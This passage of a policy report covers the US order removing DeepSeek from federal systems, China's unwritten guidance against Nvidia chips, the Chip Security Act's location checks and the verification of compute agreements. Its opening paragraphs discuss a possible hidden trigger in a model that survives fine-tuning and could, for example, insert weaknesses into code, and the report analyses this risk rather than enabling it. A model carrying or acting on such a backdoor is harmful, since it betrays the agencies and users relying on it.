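The remaining threat, a hidden trigger in the model, has the least public evidence behind it. The contractor can scan the files for ordinary malware, but not for a hidden trigger. Fine-tuning on grant applications would not guarantee removing it, because a trigger that never came up in the new training might well survive.

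The damage a trigger could do depends on what the tool is allowed to do. A summariser with no internet access could slant a summary, but it couldn't send the application to anyone. A coding assistant could insert a weakness into software that the department then runs for years. The order treats both tools the same way. A blanket rule is simpler to administer than a separate judgement about each tool, but it doesn't help anyone find the tools.

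### Whether government testers can still study the model

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so the removal duty would cover a DeepSeek model on CAISI's ordinary computers. If the order made no exception for testing, it would bar the government's own evaluators from examining one of the models the government worries about most.

Bot Mutiny describes only one way for an agency to get an exception. The agency must submit a written request that gives a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function or a national interest, and includes any other measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request. CAISI would have a good case, because testing models is its job and it could propose to run the weights on machines with no connection to the department's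 network. Testing DeepSeek's hosted service would be harder to justify, because the prompts would go to China, and prompts that test for dangerous capabilities could themselves be sensitive.

The deadline could cause more trouble than the standard. Bot Mutiny quotes the order as requiring agencies to apply "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order, though agencies presumably received their copies earlier. DeepSeek keeps releasing models, and if agencies can no longer apply, CAISI may be unable to get permission to test a later one unless CISA had already granted it a general exception.

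Johnson instead reads the rule as a requirement to apply 60 days in advance. CAISI could then still apply for each new model, but it would have to wait two months before starting, so it could not evaluate a model as quickly as it did in its joint assessment of Kimi K3. The wording quoted from the order supports the first reading. Under either reading, a standing exception for evaluators would avoid the problem, and CISA could come close to creating one by approving a single broad request from CAISI.

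Congress wrote a more generous rule in the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices. That law required exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers, as long as the agency documented how it would limit the risk. S. 765 follows the law closely, giving the budget office the same task and the same 60 days, and requiring it to consult the same officials. If the bill also carried over the TikTok exceptions, security researchers would fall into a permitted category and wouldn't need to show another department a compelling justification.

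CAISI also can't easily get around the order by hiring someone else. A contractor that ran DeepSeek as part of a federal contract could breach the clause against using prohibited products in the work. Universities and companies can still test the model at their own expense because the order does not cover private use, and it does not apply to the British institute. These groups can learn a lot, including whether the model obeys harmful requests, but they are less well placed to run tests that depend on American classified knowledge, for example about weapons. Such tests might be possible on national security systems, which the order exempts, although the December 2025 law may restrict DeepSeek on some of those systems.

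The order requires approval for testing DeepSeek, which previously needed none, and the harm to testing depends on how CISA handles requests. Kimi and Qwen are unaffected because the order names only DeepSeek.

### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry repeated its usual complaint that the United States stretches the concept of national security. The commerce ministry went further on the same day, 20 October, when its spokesperson said that the United States had acted "in disregard of the important common understandings" between the two presidents, as translated in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The spokesperson also called the measure discriminatory, demanded that Washington revoke it and said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate.

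The ministry did not say which understanding the order had breached. The presidents' September meeting produced the agreement on an incident channel and an extension of the trade truce, and neither obviously covers what software federal agencies may buy. Mullin had also issued the order two months before that meeting. The complaint makes more sense as an objection to when the order was announced, a few weeks after one summit and a few weeks before the next.

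On 19 October the State Department had also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities for alleged theft of trade secrets, including the Shanghai company Zhisuan Technology and a Beijing start-up investor. The measures include asset freezes and limits on financing, according to *美接连出台措施限制中国人工智能企业*, a Global Times report republished by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. China's commerce ministry answered both actions on the same day, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) combined the two replies in one story, so it is hard to tell how much of Beijing's anger was about DeepSeek. The sanctions threaten the named companies' assets, while the order affects only sales to federal customers, which DeepSeek may never have had.

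The ministry promised "all necessary measures", but only against actions that do substantive harm to China's interests. That condition leaves Beijing free to do nothing, and no countermeasure against the order is known. China proposed its own limits on exporting advanced AI models in the week before the announcement, so those limits can't have been a response unless Beijing knew of the order beforehand.

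In the same statement, the commerce ministry asked Washington to "make good use of the China-US AI dialogue mechanism". It used the safety talks as an argument for lifting the ban, when it could have threatened to end them in retaliation. One statement is limited evidence, especially with a presidential meeting a month away, but it fits the view that the two governments can quarrel over products and keep talking about risk.

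### The security case and its critics

The order is easiest to justify for DeepSeek's own app, because the app sends data to China. Mullin was concerned that such data, combined with public information, could produce useful intelligence about American citizens or government programmes. Agencies lose little by giving up DeepSeek, since they have plenty of other models to choose from.

In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), Zhang reports experts' warnings that restrictions could raise the cost of AI and hurt innovation without stopping the spread of Chinese models. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that the ban takes away American users' freedom to choose and that companies without a choice may end up with riskier tools. This would be a serious objection to a nationwide ban, but the order does not restrict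 private use. It has some force for federal contractors, who might find it simpler to stop using DeepSeek entirely than to keep it out of government work alone.

The order lists the security risks, so Global Times was wrong when it also complained that the American notice did not specify them. A fairer criticism is that the list mixes risks backed by evidence of very different strength. DeepSeek's public privacy policy states where the data go, and NowSecure examined the actual app. The order describes the risk from the models themselves only as a possibility and cites no published finding.

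Other American complaints about DeepSeek have little to do with protecting federal agencies. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of malicious distillation, which means using a rival's model to generate training material for one's own. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models. If that is true, American developers have a grievance, but distillation does not make a model more likely to leak an agency's documents. The advisory came out after Mullin's order.

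The order's scope is hard to reconcile with its reasons. Like the Australian direction, it leaves out the hosted services of Alibaba and Moonshot AI, yet it covers a copy of DeepSeek running in Ohio that sends nothing to China. If the danger is something hidden in the weights, the order should cover the Ohio copy, but it should also cover copies of Qwen and Kimi, which agencies remain free to buy. DHS could reply that the Act deals with one supplier at a time and that DeepSeek was the first. The numbering in the title of Mullin's order, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, allows for more orders.

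## China's guidance against Nvidia chips

Since 2024, Chinese officials have told companies, mostly in private, to limit or avoid buying Nvidia's AI chips. This is China's main refusal of American AI technology, but unlike Mullin's order against DeepSeek, it is not set out in a public document that anyone can read and criticise. Nearly everything known about the instructions comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

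### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China after the United States tightened export controls in October 2023. The H20 has fast memory but much less computing power than the chips Nvidia sells elsewhere, so it suits inference (running a finished model) better than training. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the H20. In April 2025 the US government halted H20 sales by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant licences, and China's resistance to the chip grew soon afterwards.

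| Date | Chip | What happened | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | H20 | Officials urge companies to avoid it | Unknown |
| September 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D | The internet regulator tells companies to stop tests and cancel orders | Several firms had planned to buy tens of thousands |
| November 2025 | All foreign AI chips | State-funded data centres must use Chinese chips | Projects less than 30 percent complete must remove foreign chips |
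| January 2026 | H200 | Customs officers tell import agents that the chip may not enter | Unknown |
| July 2026 | H200 | Officials plan to admit some for training | Fewer than 200,000 |
| August 2026 | H200 | ByteDance and Tencent receive the first licensed deliveries | About 10,000 each |
| Early November 2026 | H200 | Large imports still lack approval | About 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong |
| 17 November 2026 | H200 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping to China | $2.4 billion sold in the previous quarter |

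Bloomberg reported the 2025 step against the H20, the Financial Times the one against the RTX Pro 6000D, and Reuters the one covering data centres. Companies may not have minded all of them, since an instruction not to buy a chip is easy to follow if the buyer didn't much want it. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, relays a commercial explanation that the RTX Pro 6000D sold poorly because Chinese firms were waiting for something more powerful. The data-centre rule was harsher because it applied to chips that builders had already installed.

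Chinese companies did want the H200, because it is good at training. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January the US government began reviewing applications one by one. It also placed a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

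Beijing then became the main obstacle. The American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Ten such allowances would total about a million chips, at least five times what Beijing planned to admit in July. Chinese regulators told the companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong, which lies beyond China's customs border. But Hong Kong lacks suitable data centres and spare electricity, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Financial Times report (*Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*). By November the chips were piling up there, and only small quantities had crossed into the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

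The opening for Nvidia was small. Reports in late 2025 put the price for Chinese buyers at around $27,000 per chip, so the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would equal about 90,000 chips, a fraction of the Hong Kong stockpile.

The halt meant that Nvidia was withholding a chip that Beijing had been refusing. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt on 17 November and didn't say whether it was permanent. The US Commerce Department had filed new export rules the day before, but those mainly concern data centres outside China. Nvidia also had its own reason to be cautious. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week earlier in a controversy over personal ties to China. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the company reinstated him on 23 November, but that its board set up a committee on national security and export compliance.

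### How unwritten guidance works

Specialists on China call this practice "window guidance", a term from central banking, where officials privately tell banks how much to lend. Several agencies have given such guidance on chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, gave the guidance on the RTX Pro 6000D. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also deal with chip purchases, and customs officers can stop a shipment at the border.

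Typically, officials call a company's managers to a meeting, ask how many chips they want and why Chinese ones won't do, and later tell them what they may buy. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that under the July 2026 plan, companies had to explain why they needed Nvidia chips instead of local ones. The planning agency then had to approve each purchase. This is close to an import licensing system, but the criteria are not public.

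Companies comply because they need land, electricity and official approval from the state to run large data centres, and a company that ignores advice about chips could find any of these harder to get. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were rewarding data centres that used Chinese chips by cutting their power bills by up to half, which helped to offset the chips' higher electricity consumption.

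Beijing hasn't explained why it leaves the instructions unpublished, but doing so has fairly clear advantages. Officials can relax an unwritten rule without admitting a mistake, and can treat ByteDance differently from a start-up. Trade law may be another reason. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised to enforce only trade measures it had published, so a written ban on Nvidia chips would invite a complaint, while a complainant would have little to cite against an oral one.

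A published ban is in some ways easier for a supplier to deal with than unpublished guidance. DeepSeek knows which American agencies may not use its models, how an agency can request an exception and which court would hear a challenge. Nvidia has no comparable document from Beijing. A Chinese university that wants a few H200s for research can't look up whether the guidance applies to it, and neither can a foreign partner deciding whether to plan a joint project. However, the American order took months to produce and covers only federal agencies, while a few meetings in Beijing can change what China's largest private buyers do.

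Outsiders also can't easily check the press reports. The industry ministry, the planning agency and the Chinese companies did not answer Reuters' questions about the Hong Kong stockpile. Nvidia's financial results are firmer evidence, because American law punishes a listed company for misstating its sales, but its public remarks need some care. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), Huang has said that American restrictions cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. The figures may cover different periods and products, but Huang was also campaigning against the restrictions, which gave him an interest in making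 the loss sound total.

### Beijing's motives

Protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers is the best-supported motive for the guidance. The July plan allowed H200s for training but asked companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips already handle inference fairly well, so imported chips are most likely to take sales from Huawei there. A government worried mainly about something hidden in the hardware would have had little reason to treat training and inference differently. The rule for state-funded data centres also reserves a large market for domestic makers.

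Officials also feared dependence on the United States, and American policy gave them reason to. Washington blocked the H20, then allowed it within about three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. According to the Financial Times, Chinese leaders found the remark insulting, and it contributed to the guidance against the H20.

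The policy was a strange way to reduce dependence in the short run, though. Chinese companies made up part of the shortfall by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which supply roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power, by Wang's estimate. A new US rule can end access to a rented chip in Malaysia, while an H200 in a company's own building keeps working. In November, much of that rented access was at risk. The fear of dependence makes more sense as a long-term worry about software. Engineers who learn CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, write code that needs reworking to run on other companies' chips, and Huawei needs those engineers to write for its Ascend chips.

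There is less evidence that security fears motivated the guidance. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking functions in the H20, and Nvidia denied building any. Bloomberg reported that the guidance against the H20 was strongest for government and national security work, which would fit a genuine security concern. But Beijing published no test result, and it later let ByteDance and Tencent import 10,000 H200s each, so officials apparently considered the risk tolerable in commercial data centres.

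Bargaining probably explains the timing of some steps. On 15 September 2025, while Chinese and American negotiators were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. Bargaining doesn't explain the policy as a whole, though. If Beijing had refused the H20 only to get a better chip, it should have welcomed the H200, but it blocked the H200 at customs.

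### Why Beijing let some chips in

By mid-2026 Chinese developers were short of chips for training. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every step, so one faulty chip or slow connection can delay all the others. Such faults disrupt inference less, because a small group of chips can answer a user's question without waiting for the rest. Chinese chips had become good enough for much inference before they were dependable in very large training runs.

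The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with official encouragement, had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but met persistent technical failures. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. DeepSeek has since gone much further in switching its inference to Huawei chips. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

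Analysts told Feng that limited H200 imports were meant to relieve the training shortage temporarily and give domestic chipmakers time to catch up. The Jerusalem Post reports that regulators also feared holding back Chinese developers competing with American models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The reversal was therefore consistent with protecting Huawei, since it let in foreign chips mainly for work that Huawei's chips could not yet do well.

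Chinese companies want far more Nvidia chips than they can get. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had outstanding orders for more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that American rules allow Nvidia to sell in China. The orders were worth over $35 billion, but Nvidia reportedly warned its partners to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. Stan reports that the companies mainly want the cards for inference, for which Beijing would like them to use Chinese chips. They had shown little interest in a similar card in 2025, but a year of scarcity seems to have changed their minds. Beijing could still block the new cards when deliveries begin in 2027.

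### The shortage in figures

Domestic production can't fill the gap yet. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out by late August and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98 percent of capacity in November, and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

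Huawei has gained from the policy, but it does not dominate the market. The research firm IDC estimated that Huawei supplied about a fifth of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, the largest share of any Chinese maker but well below Nvidia's.

The import block clearly deprived Chinese developers of a good deal of computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that overseas data centres would give Chinese companies the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026. If that is 30 percent of their total, as Wang estimates, they would have about 2.3 million H100 equivalents inside China. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have increased the domestic stock by roughly a quarter. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from two organisations that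 may count differently.

The American rules of November added to the shortage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they require data centres outside the United States to get a licence before providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with Chinese parent companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the change "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for its next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba said it might build fewer data centres than planned. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from their larger rivals.

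The US export rules could also hurt the chipmakers Beijing wants to protect, since they tighten the conditions for foreign factories to make chips for Chinese designers. Biren Technology, a chip designer in Shanghai, says it has already moved to domestic or in-house suppliers. An industry analyst warned in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* that even designers with plenty of orders may struggle to get factory capacity. On 25 November, shares in Biren and two other designers hit their lowest levels since listing, but within a week shares in companies that supply Huawei's Ascend business were rallying, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* describes.

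Training on Chinese chips is becoming more common. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), citing the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, and that the delivery company Meituan trained one on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. These are advances on DeepSeek's failure in 2025. But according to the same article, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called the lack of computing power the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model and gave the result 50 points out of 100.

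### American warnings about Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States has also publicly told companies, including those abroad, not to use Chinese chips. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department published guidance on Chinese AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It argued that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American software or equipment, without the licence that American law requires. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who buys or uses such a product knowing of the violation also commits one, even if neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

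The US Commerce Department first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks, though its legal argument stayed the same. China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A data-centre company in a third country could therefore face American penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them on Washington's instructions.

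In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips in a national AI project. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later without explaining why. This doesn't prove that the American warning about Ascend chips worked, because the guidance wasn't a formal ban on Malaysia and Malaysian officials may have had other reasons.

The November 2026 rules narrowed third countries' choices further by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rules are meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls. Bankers have since paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia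 chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Huawei's Ascend chips might now be more attractive to the owner of such a centre, but the 2025 warning makes them legally risky, and Huawei can't supply all its customers in China.

### Safety research on two kinds of hardware

Most tests of a finished model don't depend on the chip it runs on, because a tester sends the model a question or task and scores the reply. Inspect, the open-source testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, works this way over an ordinary network connection, so the model can run on Ascend or Nvidia hardware. If a Chinese company trains an open-weight model on Ascend chips, foreign testers can also run it on Nvidia machines, provided they have code that describes its structure.

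The results may still differ a little. Chips round off their arithmetic, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so their totals differ slightly. When two next words are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too. Testers can deal with most of this by running each question many times.

Compression causes a more serious problem. Operators often store a model's parameters in eight bits or fewer to save memory, and chips support different formats for this. Huawei, for example, has developed its own eight-bit format. A compressed model differs slightly from the original and may refuse harmful requests more or less often. If a Chinese institute tests a version compressed for Ascend chips and a British institute tests one compressed for Nvidia chips, they could report different refusal rates even if both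 work carefully. They would need to state the format and test a common version before comparing results.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its answers, is harder to move from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers record and alter the model's internal calculations while it runs. Much of their code uses PyTorch, a programming framework that Huawei supports through an add-on, so simple experiments may need only small changes. Larger experiments often rely on routines written for Nvidia chips, which someone has to rewrite and recheck for Ascend. China Telecom trained its model with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, so to use PyTorch tools on it, a researcher would first have to rebuild the model's structure in PyTorch.

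Chinese developers have a strong commercial reason to reduce these differences. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), and said in August 2025 that it would open-source its chip software. FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 makers and is meant to let developers write a model once and run it on any of them. Such software would help safety researchers, but they will probably have to adapt some tools themselves, because recording everything that happens inside a model is harder than running it.

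Estimates of computing power are another shared tool, because some laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If the developer discloses the model's size and training data, the choice of chip hardly matters. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

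6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, counts only those it uses.

An outsider without these figures has to estimate the total computation from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed achieved in practice. Suppose China Telecom's 8,192 chips ran for 90 days, each with a top speed of about 7.8 × 10^14 operations per second. At 20 percent of top speed, the total is about 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 30 percent, it is about 1.5 × 10^25, well over the threshold. Analysts can base the percentage for Nvidia chips on years of published results, but they have far fewer results for Ascend chips. National totals are also harder to estimate for Ascend, because Huawei does not publish figures for its AI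 chips comparable to the sales revenue Nvidia reports each quarter.

Better software won't help researchers who can't get the chips. An American laboratory that wanted to adapt its safety tools to Ascend would need an Ascend chip, but the 2025 US guidance tolerates obtaining one only for technical analysis of the chip itself, which probably doesn't cover months of research on models. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to repeat a foreign experiment on an H200 would have had to apply for one of the few that Beijing let in, competing with ByteDance and Alibaba. Neither government is known to exempt joint safety research, and they have kept chip controls out of their AI talks, where they might have agreed on an exemption.

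## Location tracking in chips and the checking of AI agreements

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. To stop smuggling, they proposed that every advanced AI chip sold abroad have a way to verify its location. A chip licensed for export to Malaysia can end up in Shenzhen, and American officials have mostly had to rely on paperwork and occasional site visits to find out.

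China's internet regulator cited the proposal when it summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20. It said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told the company to explain the risk of back doors, which are hidden ways into a chip that its maker could use. Nvidia denied building any, and its chief security officer argued that hackers would eventually find a hidden control. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by campaigners for the bill, quotes and agrees with the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

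Outsiders can't tell who was right about the H20. The regulator published no test, and Nvidia can't easily prove that nothing is hidden in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The bill had added nothing to the H20 because Congress hadn't passed it, but it gave Beijing reasonable grounds to suspect later chips. Reuters then reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, though not in the chips themselves.

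### What the bill would require

The bill became looser over the following year. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
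| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to detect diversion: audits, attestations by a trusted company, location pings or something else |
| Study of ways to check what a chip is computing | Required | Not mentioned |
| Study of ways to alter smuggled chips | Required | Not mentioned |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it judges appropriate | Commerce may require them |
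| Changes to hardware for location checks | Not ruled out | Commerce not directed to require them |

The requirement covers exports to any foreign country, so it would apply to chips licensed for China, although the Commerce Department could vary the method by region.

The bill's clause on kill switches says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require one, so the campaigners overstate it when they say the bill explicitly forbids them. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and the bill leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. The clause would do little to reassure a Chinese regulator who worries about what Washington might privately ask of Nvidia.

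Other critics think the bill is too weak or too risky. Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips back before the auditors arrive. The March version that Rehman quotes also required Commerce to make companies report chips they couldn't account for. The June text says only that the rule "may" include this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. This objection is strongest against pings and barely applies to counting chips in a warehouse by hand.

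The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

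In July 2026 the Senate prepared to add the bill and two others on chip exports to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy statement that complained about politicised trade and damage to supply chains but did not mention back doors. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills. Congress had not released the final text. If it keeps the one-year deadline and passes in December, exported chips might not need any mechanism until the end of 2027.

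### Nvidia's own tracking tool

In 2025, without waiting for legislation, Nvidia introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that shows data-centre operators the location, power use and temperature of their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that operators could choose whether to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use it, but gave no start date. The tool supplies records for Commerce Department audits and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is far fewer than the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong that month.

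Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict Nvidia's 2025 denial. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as open-source software that an operator knowingly installs, whereas the Chinese regulator alleged something hidden. But the tool does show that existing chips can help prove their identity and location without new hardware, which was part of the regulator's claim. The tool looks harmless because operators choose to install it, but an operator who must install it to stay in business no longer has that choice.

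### How a chip proves where it is

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool judges location partly from communication delays. The ping method in the bill also relies on delay and works roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, which the bill calls a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
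2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of chips. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

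maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

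A chip could be farther away than the fibre figure if someone cheats with a radio link, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds could then be up to 1,500 km away. That limit is still good enough for many smuggling cases. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

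Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small network delays greatly affect the location estimate. At that accuracy, the server may be unable to determine which side of a border a chip is on, and it can't identify the building.

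The calculation also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracts it can put a cheap computer next to the server to answer for the chip while the chip runs in China. A chip that stops answering might be broken, switched off or smuggled, and only a visit can show which.

Even a perfectly accurate location check does not show who is using a chip or for what. When ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, the checks can correctly place every chip there without showing that ByteDance is using them.

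### Why an AI agreement needs more than location

If the United States and China agreed to tell each other about every training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, each would need to know how many chips the other has and what those chips are doing. No such agreement exists, and by November 2026 the two governments had only discussed guardrails.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. At 40 percent of that speed, it completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10^25 operations needs roughly 3,300 chips. By a rough estimate, China has about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at home, so one run would use 0.14 percent of them. An inventory that missed 1 percent of the chips could miss enough for seven such runs. The chips for one run would draw perhaps 5 megawatts, which is hard to spot among ordinary data centres.

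How hard a violation is to hide therefore depends heavily on the compute threshold. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would need about 330,000 chips and 500 megawatts, and it would be very hard to hide. Some proposals set the threshold much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes banning training above 10^24 operations and monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

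The American bill would help count only some of the chips. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and Rehman wants to make that record compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. But the June text exempts chips inside the United States, so China would learn nothing from the record about American computing power. The record would also contain no Huawei chips.

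### Checking what the chips did

The best-known proposal for checking chip use is in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, a developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records the data used between saves. The developer gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each save so that it can't rewrite the record later. The inspectors then choose some stretches of training at random, repeat them from the saved parameters, and check whether they arrive at the next save.

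They need to repeat surprisingly little. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and they check *k* of them, they catch the developer with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 5 percent of the record is false, 60 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding a false part. For a run divided into 10,000 stretches, those checks require 0.6 percent of the original computation.

This check tests a run that the developer declared. To find undeclared runs, Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the parameters they are working on. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer has to match each fingerprint to a declared run. In the example of 3,300 hidden chips among 2.3 million, sampling about 2,100 chips would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the hidden ones. But inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on their list, and they have to trust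 that the fingerprint a chip stores is accurate.

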